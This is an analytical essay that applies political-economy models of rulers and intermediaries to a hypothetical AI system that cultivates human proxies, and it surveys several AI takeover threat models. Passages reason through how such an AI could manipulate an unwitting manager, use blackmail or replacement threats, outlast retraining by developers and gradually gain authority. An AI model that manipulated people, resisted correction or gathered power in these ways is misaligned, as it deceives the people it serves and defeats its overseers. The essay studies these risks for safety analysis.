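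Rulers face a similar problem in keeping the support of their inner circles. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024) extends a well-known model in which a ruler and a challenger compete for the support of a few insiders. The challenger can offer a generous first payment but cannot credibly promise to keep the same people on afterwards. If insiders are sure of their places under the current ruler, he can therefore keep their support for less than the challenger offers. If they are as unsure of him as of the challenger, he has to match the whole offer. In a numerical example with 10,000 people and an inner circle of 300, the ruler has about 20,780 units left to spend as he likes if his insiders are secure, and nothing if they are equally unsure of both sides.

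The first calculation also assumed the proxy would have no income without the patron. If the proxy could earn 6 a period elsewhere, only 4 a period would be at stake, and secure loyalty would be worth 40 rather than 100. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models a subordinate's loyalty as a choice that depends on such alternatives. People with good alternatives have less to lose by leaving, and they are often the most capable. A Nigerian warrant chief, for example, had fewer alternatives to British support than an emir did.

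### Loyal deputies and able ones

Hiring competent subordinates increases the risk of betrayal, as Egorov and Sonin (2026) explain in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of research on dictatorship. Their earlier paper, *Dictators and Their Viziers*, presented the first formal model of this trade-off between loyalty and competence. In the model, an enemy of the ruler tries to win over the ruler's chief deputy, the vizier. A competent vizier can tell whether the enemy is strong or weak, and so knows when he would gain from betraying the ruler. A less competent vizier is safer staying loyal because he cannot tell.

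Weak rulers have the most reason to choose a less able vizier, because plots against them are more likely to succeed. They also find it harder to secure loyalty, because they are less likely to survive long enough to reward or punish the vizier later. In a 2013 Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, a co-author called the paper's model a "toy model", good for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts.

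In that model the threat comes from an outsider, but deputies often want the ruler's position. Egorov and Sonin cite an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. Most economic models of organizations take for granted who is the principal and who is the agent. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, drop this assumption because there may be no stronger third party to guarantee a dictator's position. If the ruler breaks a promise, the deputy can attempt a coup. A coup may be the only alternative to obedience, since resigning could lead to prison or death. A deputy who succeeds becomes the ruler and then needs a deputy too.

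Competent deputies are more dangerous in this model for two reasons. They are more likely to win, and they have more to gain from winning because they would be better at preventing the next coup, according to the summary in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026). Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, describes three patterns that result:

- Rulers who are too incompetent to trust that they would win a contest for power tend to govern alone, as Idi Amin did in Uganda. So do rulers whose office is so profitable that any deputy would want it.
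- Rulers who do take a deputy usually choose someone neither too incompetent nor too competent. Gehlbach names this pattern after Stalin's right-hand man, Vyacheslav Molotov.
- Very competent rulers can afford very competent deputies. Kemal Atatürk relied for years on İsmet İnönü, who later succeeded him as president of Turkey.

These leaders are also illustrations, and each could have had other reasons for the choice. But the model explains why a patron's own ability should affect how capable a partner it can risk choosing, which the vizier model does not.

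A ruler might try to make promises to a partner more believable by giving the partner enough power to defend what was promised. Jack Paine's paper in the same conference session examines the drawback that the partner can also use this power to attack the ruler. A ruler who foresees this may risk a revolt rather than share power.

### An AI system as the patron

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that principal-agent theory can help explain why AI agents scheme against the people who delegate work to them. In the proxy model, the AI delegates to humans instead, so each of the theory's assumptions needs to be rechecked.

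Padró i Miquel and Yared assume that the patron cannot observe effort, but an AI system might observe a great deal of it. The freight adviser reads the manager's budgets and messages and knows whether the manager approved its last request for access. A patron that can see effort does not need to punish bad luck. If its threats are strong enough to prevent disobedience, it may never need to punish at all. The recurring interventions would then disappear, along with some of the visible signs of control. They would return only to the extent that important work happened out of the patron's sight. The adviser can see how the manager voted on a proposal, for example, but perhaps not how hard the manager argued for it in person.

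The model also assumes that the patron can use force, which most AI systems could not. The version closest to their situation is an extension in which the patron can pay the intermediary as well as punish him. The relationship can then settle into one of two long-run patterns, sometimes depending on its early history. If there are many large disturbances early on, it settles into the familiar cycle of force and cooperation. If there are few, the patron may never use force and instead alternate between paying the intermediary and withholding payment, while the intermediary works hard throughout. This peaceful pattern requires both sides to care enough about the future.

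An AI system without force could have only a weaker form of the peaceful pattern. An empire could fall back on direct rule if its intermediary failed, but the freight adviser cannot take the manager's seat and cast the vote itself. Its ordinary punishment is to stop helping, so the manager loses only the value of that help. Rewards can therefore still sustain cooperation, but only with proxies who value the help highly and expect it to continue.

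An AI system might know a proxy's secrets, and blackmail would then give it something more like force. But a secret stays public once it is out, so the system could not end the punishment and later resume it, as a government can with a military intervention. Carrying out the threat would also remove the proxy's reason to obey and might lead investigators to the system. Blackmail therefore does not fit the cycle of punishment and cooperation, and a proxy might reasonably doubt that the system would carry out the threat.

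Replacing the proxy might be a better threat. In another extension of the model, the patron can replace an intermediary with an identical one at some cost. If that cost is low enough, the patron punishes only by replacement, and otherwise only by force. An AI system that advises two hundred managers already has possible successors, though the company may take years to put one of them on the same committee. The extension also assumes that a dismissed intermediary simply leaves. An unwitting proxy might do so, which would make replacement easy, but a witting one could tell others about the arrangement and might become most dangerous just after dismissal.

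The commitment problem remains when the patron is an AI system, and it probably becomes worse. A court would be unlikely to enforce a secret promise by an AI system that may have no legal standing. The system might also be unable to keep its promise if its developers retrained or replaced it. If a proxy put the chance of this at 20% each period, the earlier loyalty calculation would apply, and the value of loyalty would fall from 100 to about 36. Developers who regularly replaced their systems could therefore weaken a proxy's loyalty without knowing that the proxy existed. The effect would be smaller if each new system had the same aims and could recognize the previous system's proxies.

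In a repeated relationship, both sides behave well because they expect to need each other later. But an AI system that was becoming more capable might need people less each year. A proxy who foresaw this would have reason to distrust any reward promised for after a takeover, even if they expected the system to survive. The system could reduce the problem by giving rewards in small amounts as the work was done, so that neither side had to trust the other with much. It could also give the proxy control of something the system needed, such as the budget for its servers, but the proxy could then use that control against it, which is Paine's problem again.

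A stable disposition and a good reputation might make an AI system's promises more believable than a ruler's. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) suggests thinking of an AI system's defection less as an intention than as a disposition that results from how people built and trained it. A system with a stable disposition to reward its helpers might keep doing so even when it would gain by breaking its word. It could also build a reputation by dealing fairly with many people. But a proxy would have trouble verifying the disposition, and a reputation would help less the more secret the arrangement was, because proxies who did not know about one another could not compare experiences.

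An unwitting proxy makes no decision about loyalty. The freight manager cannot weigh a reward for disclosure against years of future help, because the manager does not know there is anything to disclose. The calculation of 100 against 36 therefore does not apply to the kind of proxy that may matter most. The AI system would not have to reward silence or make promises. Its help could still influence the manager, who might learn, without asking why, that approving requests tends to bring better forecasts. But the system could not tell such a proxy its aims, so it would have to rely on people whose ordinary ambitions already served those aims.

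That could change quickly if the manager found out. The manager would then have to decide for the first time whether to be loyal, with no agreed reward and new evidence that the system had misled them. A patron that had saved money by keeping its proxy ignorant might have to offer a great deal just when its promises were least believable.

The models of deputies also suggest which people an AI system would choose. If its position were weak, it would have reason to avoid anyone who could tell when it was vulnerable. It could still choose competent people. A manager could be excellent at running freight and able to win a promotion and a board vote, but know too little about how developers test or replace AI systems to judge well when the system might lose its position. The trade-off between loyalty and competence would then be milder for an AI system than for a dictator, whose deputies usually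 need to understand politics to be useful.

A deputy could also still replace the principal, whether the deputy is the human or the AI system. A human proxy who discovered the arrangement could try to take control of the AI system and use it for personal ends, which would be close to an AI-enabled coup. Formally, though, the AI system is the deputy and the company is the principal, so the company has the dictator's problem of how capable a deputy it can safely employ. A dictator who fears an able deputy can choose a less capable one, but a freight company that did so might lose customers to a rival with a better AI adviser.

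## Statistical studies of when rulers use and replace intermediaries

The model by Padró i Miquel and Yared does not explain why patrons take on intermediaries or why they later stop using them. Researchers have studied both questions by comparing many villages, districts or states. Some of their results suggest that rulers use intermediaries mainly until they can do the work themselves, though there are large exceptions.

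### Armed groups and chiefs in eastern Congo

The most detailed evidence comes from North Kivu, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo where hundreds of armed groups have operated since the 1990s. Henn, Marchais and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, reconstructed the history of 106 villages there. They found 249 episodes since 1990 in which one of 41 armed groups, including the Congolese army and police, controlled a village for at least a month. They also collected information on the 306 chiefs who had held office in these villages since 1950.

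An armed group that takes a village may not know who can afford to pay taxes, and the villagers may see it as an invader. The chief knows the villagers and often has authority over their land. In 68% of the episodes, the chief organized the collection of a head tax. Chiefs judged disputes in 23%, recruited fighters in 16%, and held meetings to persuade villagers to accept the group in 25%. Foreign or foreign-backed groups depended more on this persuasion, and chiefs campaigned for them in 35% of episodes, compared with 10% for local militias.

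However, the chief can side with the villagers. Suppose a household could pay 10 in tax, but the chief reports that it can pay only 4. The household can then share the 6 it saves with the chief. To prevent this, the group has to make honesty worth more to the chief than his share. Henn and colleagues take this reasoning from an economic model of supervisors who can accept bribes. The reasoning implies that a chief is worth using only while his knowledge and standing bring in more than the group spends to keep him honest.

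To measure a chief's power, the researchers asked villagers and local experts more than 20 questions, including whether he had gone through the proper enthronement ceremony, whether he was charismatic or a good manager, and whether he could control the rain (56% of respondents said their chief could). They combined the answers into one score, in which beliefs about supernatural powers had a large weight. To do this they used factor analysis, which looks for a single underlying quantity that could explain why the answers rise and fall together.

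These ratings could be misleading, because villagers might remember a chief as powerful if he had run the village for an armed group. The researchers therefore made a second score, which predicts a chief's power from facts such as his dates, whether he was related to the previous chief and whether he was the traditional owner of the land. They also counted the number of active witches during his reign as a fact, but it hardly affected the score. Land ownership changes the score by slightly more than one point.

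The researchers then built one index of how much each group ruled through the chief and another of how much it ruled directly. One unit on either index is a standard deviation, a measure of how much the episodes typically differ. The table gives the change in the first index minus the change in the second, so a positive number means a shift towards indirect rule. Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

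| Comparison | Armed groups other than state forces | Including the army and police |
|---|---|---|
| Chief one point more powerful, by ratings | +0.44 (0.24) | +0.25 (0.19) |
| Chief one point more powerful, by facts | +1.00 (0.31) | +0.81 (0.29) |
| Chief has the same ethnicity as most villagers | +0.79 (0.32) | +0.80 (0.36) |
| Chief has the same ethnicity as most of the group | −0.79 (0.29) | −0.48 (0.30) |
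| One more year of control | −0.30 (0.11) | −0.32 (0.10) |

Armed groups delegated more to powerful chiefs, especially judging disputes and running the village, but they did not delegate noticeably more taxation or recruitment. This fits the idea that a chief is most useful where force works badly, since armed men can collect a toll at a roadblock more easily than they can get villagers to accept a verdict. Groups also relied more on chiefs who shared the villagers' ethnicity, and less on chiefs who shared the armed group's ethnicity and so had less of an advantage over the group.

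A strong chief may have been little threat to the group, because his influence over villagers did not give him the means to defeat soldiers. The result therefore may not contradict the models of dictators and deputies, in which an able deputy is dangerous.

The second finding is that the longer groups stayed, the more directly they ruled. They took over judging disputes from chiefs. Chiefs still collected the head tax, but the groups added tolls and taxes on mills and markets, which they collected themselves. Chiefs also campaigned for the groups much less, and the groups did not hold more campaigns of their own to make up for it. Henn and colleagues suggest that the chiefs' early campaigns had helped villagers accept the groups, which could then do more without the chiefs.

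### Memory and other explanations

This study depends on what people in 2015 remembered about events up to 25 years earlier. The researchers spent a week in each village with five to ten people who knew its history, then asked six randomly chosen households the main questions in private. They helped people date events by linking them to things like an attack, a flood or the opening of a school, and the dates agreed well with other records of the war. These precautions help less with judgements, such as who really held political power, because people who know how an episode ended may remember its beginning differently.

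The comparisons between chiefs also use only 102 to 135 of the 249 episodes, partly because they leave out the army and police and partly because information is missing. When the army and police are added, the result for the fact-based score holds, but two of the other estimates in the table become small enough that they could be due to chance. Henn and colleagues nonetheless write that adding these forces preserves their results.

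The shift over time is harder to interpret. Henn and colleagues compare each episode with itself and try to allow for changes that affected the whole region. But within an unbroken episode, each calendar year also adds a year of experience, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. A general drift towards direct rule in North Kivu could therefore be mistaken for learning. Such a drift is plausible, because villagers' belief in their chiefs' supernatural powers declined steadily over the period.

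Working for an armed group may also have weakened the chiefs' authority. Many people regarded chiefs who collaborated with the RCD, a large foreign-backed rebel group, as traitors. If chiefs lost authority, groups would have turned to direct rule because their intermediaries had become less useful, even if the groups had learned nothing. The study cannot rule this out because it does not directly measure how much a group knew, or how legitimate villagers thought it was, over time.

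### Population collapse in colonial Mexico

In sixteenth-century Mexico, the intermediaries did become less useful. After the conquest, the Spanish crown gave many conquistadors an *encomienda*, the right to collect tribute and labour from particular communities. In return, holders had to keep order, defend the area and convert its people. The *encomenderos* relied on existing Native systems of tribute, but they were Spaniards, unlike emirs or village chiefs, who came from the governed society.

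The crown soon wanted to take back the power it had given away. In 1542 it announced laws to limit the encomenderos' rights, but those in Peru rebelled, overthrew the colonial government and executed the viceroy. The king backed down. Over the following decades, however, the crown replaced many encomenderos in Mexico with salaried officials.

*From Conquest to Centralization* (Garfias and Sellars 2017) argues that mass death allowed the Spanish crown to stop ruling through encomenderos and rule directly. Central Mexico lost about 90% of its Native population in the first century of Spanish rule. With fewer people and broken communities, the crown had less reason to fear an uprising, and so less need for encomenderos to prevent one. The encomenderos also received less tribute, so they had less to defend and less money to resist with.

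To test this, Garfias and Sellars measured the share of each district's encomiendas that the crown had taken over by 1550, 1570, 1600 and 1645. When a district's population fell by about 60%, the crown's share rose by about 8 percentage points more than it otherwise would have.

That estimate could be too low, because encomenderos who overworked their labourers may have caused some of the deaths. Garfias and Sellars therefore looked for deaths unrelated to who governed. Outbreaks of a disease called *cocoliztli* tended to occur when heavy rain followed a severe drought, and tree rings show where this happened. Using only the population losses predicted by this weather, they estimate that the same 60% fall raised the crown's share by about 29 percentage points. This assumes that the weather affected the crown's control only by killing people. Drought might also have weakened encomenderos by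 ruining their crops, although the estimate adjusts for the general dryness of each period.

Encomiendas lasted well into the eighteenth century in Yucatán, which the Spaniards had struggled to conquer. The Maya population remained fairly dense, and nearly everyone spoke dialects the others could understand, which would have made a revolt easier to organize. Spanish settlers also had few other ways to get rich there, so the crown kept granting encomiendas to attract them.

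Removing intermediaries can also cause the disorder they were supposed to prevent. In *When State Building Backfires*, Garfias and Sellars (2018) study rebellions in Mexico from the late eighteenth century to the war of independence. They argue that efforts to strengthen the central state divided national and local elites, which weakened local peacekeeping and made it easier for peasant revolts to start and spread.

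In the earlier Mexican case, a lower threat of revolt led to direct rule. In other theories, rulers take direct control when revolt is especially likely. Broman (2023), in *Indirect rule and mass threat*, uses a formal model to argue that either a high or a low threat can lead to direct rule. A ruler with little to fear has no need to share revenue with an intermediary who keeps order, while a ruler who expects an uprising may not want to depend on an intermediary who could fail to stop it. Broman illustrates the model with historical cases, which are weaker evidence than a statistical test. But if the model is right, a growing threat could lead one ruler to keep its intermediaries and another to replace them.

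### Institutions that rulers found in place

Gerring, Ziblatt and colleagues (2011) argue in *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* that a dominant power is more likely to rule indirectly where the weaker territory already has a centralized government. They find support for this both in the age of imperialism and among present-day states.

Müller-Crepon (2020), in *Continuity or Change?*, finds that which empire ruled also mattered. In data from eight British colonies, the British put in less administrative effort and gave local authorities more power where centralized institutions already existed. In the emirates of Northern Nigeria, for example, districts tended to be larger, with fewer colonial officials and better-funded local treasuries. South-eastern Nigeria had no such institutions, so the British had to appoint warrant chiefs. The French did not follow this pattern.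 They had more administrators, a standard plan for their colonies and an ideology that favoured transforming the societies they ruled.

French colonization ended the lines of succession of about seven in ten precolonial states, twice the share under British rule. The difference also appears among neighbouring colonies on the West African coast, which is evidence against the explanation that the British colonized places that were easier to rule indirectly.

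Evidence from British colonies suggests that intermediaries are not always temporary. According to Müller-Crepon's summary for the African Economic History Network, about two-thirds of precolonial states in these colonies had an indigenous ruler throughout the colonial period. British officials had decades to learn about these places, far longer than most armed groups in North Kivu stayed in a village. They may have kept the rulers because direct rule would have cost more and gained them little. The survival of these lines of succession shows that a patron can find a local ruler useful long after learning how the place works, though it does not prove that the rulers kept much power.

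### Powerful chiefs and respectful villagers

In Sierra Leone, the intermediaries kept their power after British rule ended. In 1896 the British made a set of paramount chiefs the only local government in the interior. A council of local notables chooses each paramount chief, who serves for life, from families that the British recognized as "ruling families." Sierra Leone became independent in 1961, but the chiefs and their subordinates remained effectively the only local government until 2004.

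*Chiefs* (Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson, 2013) uses the number of ruling families in each of Sierra Leone's 149 chieftaincies to measure how much competition a chief faces. Where there are more families, a candidate has to win over more people, and a family that governs badly is more likely to lose the next election. The researchers interviewed elders to count the families. The number often depended on historical accidents, such as whether a family had a male heir or how many leaders an invading war party had brought.

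People did better where chiefs faced more competition. Moving from the quarter of chieftaincies with the fewest families, which averaged 1.8, to the quarter with the most, which averaged 7.7, went with:

- a rise of about 7 percentage points in literacy, in a country where only about a third of people could read
- a rise of 2.3 points in the share of people working outside agriculture, from a base of 11%
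- a fall of 13 points in the share of young children with moderate or severe anaemia.

Acemoglu and colleagues find no sign in British tax assessments from around 1900 that places with more families were richer to begin with, but those records cover only 87 chieftaincies and leave a wide margin of error. Places with more families were slightly closer to railways and large towns. Adjusting for geography reduces the estimated effects on education by about 1 percentage point.

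Where chiefs faced little competition, people were more likely to say that citizens should have more respect for authority, and less likely to say that citizens should question their leaders more. They were also more likely to attend community meetings, belong to local groups and help clear the roads.

Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this to the chiefs' control over land. A farmer who needs a chief's permission to use a field has good reason to attend his meetings and stay on good terms with him. After years of building that relationship, the farmer may not want the chief to lose power. The researchers think that powerful chiefs had captured village organizations, and that busy meetings were a sign of the chiefs' control rather than of a healthy community. One chief told them he could decide how people voted in national elections: "if I say left they go left."

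The survey question asked about authority in general, though, so it does not directly measure what people thought of their own chief. People under a powerful chief may also have been more guarded with interviewers. And they had less schooling, which might itself make people more deferential. The study does not separate these possibilities.

Whichever is right, approval is poor evidence that people are free of an intermediary's control. Employees who depended on the freight manager for promotions might sincerely praise both the manager and the AI adviser.

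### Could an AI system outgrow its proxies?

The studies suggest that rulers tend to rely on intermediaries while they lack the knowledge or legitimacy to govern without them. Some rulers keep their intermediaries even after gaining what they lacked, as in British Africa, and some take over because the intermediaries have become weaker, as in Mexico. All the rulers in these studies had soldiers, so the studies provide little evidence about a patron without force.

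An AI system could replace its proxies, as the armed groups in Congo did, only if it could acquire what it had needed them for. Knowledge would probably be easier to acquire, because the freight adviser could learn a great deal by watching what managers do with its advice. But experience alone would not give it formal authority. An armed group can start judging disputes as soon as villagers tolerate it, whereas the adviser could approve budgets only if the board changed the company's rules.

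A board that trusts its manager might come to trust the manager's AI adviser too. Chiefs in North Kivu may have won acceptance for armed groups by campaigning for them, and a respected manager could unintentionally do the same for the adviser by crediting it with every good quarter. After a few years, letting the adviser approve small budgets itself might seem to the board like a sensible way to save time.

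The system would also have to stay in place long enough. Episodes of armed control lasted about four years on average, and a company might replace its AI system several times in that time. Each replacement would interrupt the process unless the new system had the same aims and received the old one's permissions and reputation. The permissions might carry over automatically, because companies usually attach them to a role or an account rather than to a particular model.

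Finally, the proxies would have to accept being replaced. The encomenderos rebelled when they still had a great deal to lose. By the earlier loyalty calculation, a witting proxy who expected to be replaced would be more tempted to betray the system. An unwitting proxy might not object, as when the freight manager is glad to stop approving routine budgets and doesn't realize that those approvals were part of what made the manager useful to the system.

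## AI threat models that run through people

An AI system would have to win over its human proxies before it could outgrow them. Kokotajlo's argument from the conquistadors is vague about how this would happen, since the AI advisers "somehow" end up ruling the people they advise. Other writers give more specific but very different accounts of which people an AI system would need, what those people would get and how long the bargain would last.

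### A dictator's adviser

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that companies should build AI systems that explain the world instead of acting in it. In support, they describe how a "rogue" system, one outside human control, might gain influence. Such a system would depend on human industry for energy and hardware until robots are as dexterous and common as people.

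The system could gain power most easily where power is concentrated. In a strongly hierarchical government or company, it would only have to influence the leaders, who direct everyone below them. For example, a dictator might act for the system in exchange for technological or political advantages. If the system could hack, it might also obtain money or material for blackmail. Leaders under its influence could build more data centres, weaken AI regulation and speed up progress in robotics.

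Progress in robotics would also hasten the end of the arrangement. Bengio and colleagues expect a deal with a self-preserving AI system to last only until the system can take over, because such deals hold when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. A dictator who paid for robot factories would remove the system's main reason to keep the bargain.

The arrangement could also end early if someone disclosed it. Some people are hard to persuade, so each attempt risks revealing part of the plan. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system could reduce this risk by first building trust over a long time, or by only nudging people who are already choosing between two options. A system that expected its developers to shut it down or replace it would have more reason to risk exposure.

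The paper covers this route in only a few paragraphs, and it may make dictators look too easy to capture. A dictator depends on generals and officials who can refuse orders. A ruler who avoids able deputies for fear of a coup also has similar reasons to be wary of a very able AI adviser. But the ruler might trust the adviser more than any general because an AI cannot hold office.

### A movement of supporters

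*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, starts with the public instead of its leaders. The post imagines an AI system that understands psychology and politics extremely well but can't seize infrastructure. The system runs in one large data centre and would lose much of its ability if it moved. Nobody would let it build a drone factory, and it avoids anything that carries even a small risk of shutdown.

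The post considers whether the system could simply win over a few people at the company that runs it. That might split the company unless the system won over all the main decision-makers at almost the same time. Even if it succeeded, legislators, voters or other countries could become alarmed and have it shut down. The system therefore needs a great many people who would object to losing it.

It would begin with people who readily take up fanatical new beliefs, whom the post puts at perhaps 25–30% of the public. As this group grew, institutions would gain by representing it or selling to it, and richer people would follow out of self-interest. The same material would mean something different to each audience. Believers would see it as something like a religion. More sceptical supporters would treat the religion as a metaphor for an economic partnership between people and AI. The most sophisticated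 readers would conclude that the system was going to win and that they might as well help. The less credulous groups would also have a reason not to enlighten the more credulous ones.

Nearly all these supporters would be witting proxies, since they would know they were helping an AI system, but few would understand what it was trying to do. With their support, the system could get its limits loosened without breaking any of them. Society's values partly determine what people allow AI systems to do, so a system that helped change those values could later do openly what people had once forbidden.

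The post cites no data for its figure of 25–30%, and its author calls the story highly speculative. The author also concedes that it works only if AI stays at this middling level of ability for a long time and the most capable systems run in only a few data centres. If several companies had equally persuasive systems, one company's system could compete for the same followers or tell the believers what the sophisticated readers had been told.

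### Groups set against each other

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) presents an early mathematical model of why people who share a threat from AI might fail to unite. In the model, the division benefits a human "AI replacement movement", which opposes restrictions on replacing human workers, while a "pro-human movement" wants them. The model can help show how many people a misaligned AI system would need to win over, although it is not about such a system.

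The two sides fight a series of battles, which could be lawsuits, strikes or votes. The pro-human movement has *m* equal parts and its opponents have *n*. The opponents' total strength is *s* times that of the pro-human movement. One part from each side fights at a time, and the larger part is more likely to win. In the simplest version, the pro-human movement wins each battle with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + *sm*/*n*).

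It wins the whole conflict when it is *n* battles ahead and loses when it is *m* battles behind.

A united pro-human movement has a 60% chance of beating opponents that are four times as strong in total but divided into ten parts. Its chance falls to 39% if it splits in two, and to about 8% if it splits in three. If the opponents are only twice as strong, though, a movement split in two does slightly better than a united one, at 84% against 80%, because it can survive losing the first battle. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best once the opponents are strong enough.

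Each member of the pro-human movement then decides whether to support greater unity, which requires a sacrifice now for a possible benefit later. In the example with the stronger opponent, moving from two parts to one raises the chance of winning by about 21 percentage points. Members would therefore agree only if they valued victory nearly five times as much as what they would sacrifice. People who care little about the future, underestimate the threat or think the result is already certain are less likely to agree. Park and Tegmark call members "collaborationist" if they expect to gain from the other side's victory. These members would oppose unity even if it required no sacrifice.

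In the model, any one member can block an alliance, so an AI system could keep its opponents divided by favouring just one of them, such as a profession that expected to gain from automation. But real alliances can often go ahead without a reluctant member, in which case the system would have to win over many more.

The evidence for the model is also thin. One of its examples is Keep America Beautiful, an anti-littering group. The packaging industry and its associates created the group, and its advertisements shifted responsibility for waste from companies to individuals. Park and Tegmark selected the examples to illustrate their predictions, and they describe this support as preliminary. Their word "collaborationist" suggests betrayal, as "collaboration" does in the history of empire, even when someone sincerely disagrees about which side deserves to win.

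### A leader with obedient machines

"AI-Enabled Coups", a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, starts with a leader who wants to stop depending on other people. Today even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. AI systems that obeyed one person could replace all of them, as well as the allies who had helped that person take power. The leader would then not have to reward anyone, whereas an AI system that works through human proxies has to reward them because it cannot replace them.

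The report describes two other dangers. The head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which each generation of systems would build into the next until some of them controlled weapons. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design.

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* tells a story about secret loyalty. In 2027 the CEO of the leading AI company fears that the government will push him aside. He asks an unmonitored AI model that never refuses requests whether it could make the company's other systems loyal to him. He then pretends to investigate insider threats and gets a few submissive employees to grant him the access he needs. Copies of the model retrain the company's systems, which then advise nearly every ambitious person in the country. The systems give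 the CEO and his allies better advice than they give anyone else, and quietly undermine his rivals. Eventually he governs like a shogun, while the president keeps the title and ceremonial duties.

The story assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, but that nobody can confidently check what those goals are. It also assumes that one company is far ahead of the others and has a power-hungry CEO. Members of the team guess that, if AI systems do not take over themselves, a CEO has a 2% to 20% chance of using AI to become dictator.

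The president in this story resembles the local rulers who served the British Empire as intermediaries, keeping their thrones while following a Resident's "advice". The CEO is the patron, at least if the AI systems really are loyal to him.

### Losing control without a plotter

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no leader or AI system tried to take it. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not work without people. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. A government that needs its citizens' taxes, work and military service has to give them some of what they want, but it would have less reason to if it could live on taxes from AI profits.

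Competition would drive the change. Companies that kept humans closely involved would lose business to companies that let AI systems decide. The winners could then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people. Strikes would lose their force, and boycotts by consumers with less income would have less effect. People might still become richer in absolute terms while losing their share of influence. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until many could not afford necessities.

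Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would not prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. If they are right, careers like the freight manager's could have an innocent explanation, because competition would also reward people who delegated to an honest adviser.

The table compares the terms of the bargain in each account.

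| Account | Why people are needed | Who gains | What they get | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Robots are scarce | Leaders who hold concentrated power | Technology and political advantages | The AI system becomes able to take over, or someone leaks the plan |
| *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* | The AI system cannot seize infrastructure and could be shut down | A mass movement, then institutions and elites | Something to believe in, prosperity, a place on the winning side | AI abilities advance quickly, or people recognize the campaign |
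| Park and Tegmark | The replacement movement needs divided opponents | Opponents who expect to benefit from AI | Income, or a future they prefer | The opponents unite |
| Forethought and AI Futures Project | The leader needs staff until AI can replace them | One leader or a small group | Control of a state | Oversight catches the plot, or misaligned systems turn on the leader |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Economies and states run on human work | Companies and governments that delegate most | Growth and an edge over competitors | Nobody has a convincing answer |

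### Who is using whom?

In another possible ending to the CEO's story, the AI systems were using him all along. AI Futures Project says that a CEO using loyal AI and an AI exploiting a CEO would look "basically identical from the outside". In both cases the systems make him popular, weaken his rivals and hide their real loyalty from inspectors. Forethought describes a similar possibility, in which a coup succeeds for a while before the misaligned systems that carried it out take power themselves.

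Watching AI systems for longer does not necessarily show whether they serve a CEO or are using him. Suppose an observer thinks the first explanation is four times as likely as the second, then sees the systems win the CEO an election, ruin a competitor and pass a safety test. If each event is equally likely under either explanation, the odds stay at four to one, however many such events the observer sees.

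The explanations lead to different predictions only when the CEO orders something that would damage the systems' own aims, such as giving auditors full access or training a successor with different goals. A refusal would be more informative than obedience, because a patient system might accept a loss to keep his trust. The CEO also has little reason to give such orders while the systems are helping him win.

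He is therefore in much the same position as the outside observer, because his plan requires him to trust goals he has no reliable way to inspect. AI Futures Project hopes this risk will deter people tempted to build secretly loyal systems. It might not deter someone who believes he is about to lose power anyway, like the CEO in the story.

The same confusion could arise with a mass movement. A reader of *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* commented that an AI company might try to sway public opinion in its favour, and the author agreed that a company could simply tell a capable system to do it. Followers would see the same messages whether the company or the system had chosen the goal.

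Some precautions would help whether a CEO was using an AI system to seize power or the AI system was using the CEO. AI Futures Project suggests that no single person or AI system should understand a company's entire monitoring system, and that models used inside the company should follow the same published rules as powerful models elsewhere. Who was in control would matter more once a takeover had begun. Removing a CEO who was in control would leave behind AI systems that were still loyal to him, whereas an AI system that had been using the CEO could look for another proxy.

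### Objections and replies

A system clever enough to manage human proxies might soon be able to do without them. AI has progressed extremely fast in some skills. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI programs for the board game Go spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. Robots could also become cheap. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that large-scale production could bring this below $1. If AI skills and robots both advanced this quickly, an AI system might need people too briefly for a proxy's career to matter.

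An AI system can get better at Go without new power stations, but it would need physical infrastructure to do without people. It could surpass every human strategist and still have to wait years for people to build the robots, chips and power plants. Even if it depended on people only briefly, that period could be dangerous. Cortés and the Tlaxcalans, for example, needed each other for only about two years.

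Current systems may also have no aims stable enough to pursue through people. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considered most large language models of the time "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that AI agents are far less reliable than they are capable, and that this protects people from a sudden takeover for now. An AI adviser that gave excellent forecasts one month and absurd ones the next would have trouble keeping a human proxy.

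Hubinger is still very worried about future systems. Bensinger and colleagues, who work with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that AI smarter than people is very likely to behave as if it had goals, and probably the wrong ones. These are forecasts, so they can't show that any present system is cultivating proxies. A better reply is that an AI wouldn't need a long-term plan, because a steady tendency like the freight adviser's would be enough. Skorburg's argument is weaker against such a tendency, since an unreliable adviser could still be biased on average. Skorburg does expect slower harm as people rebuild their work around what AI can do, which is closer to gradual disempowerment.

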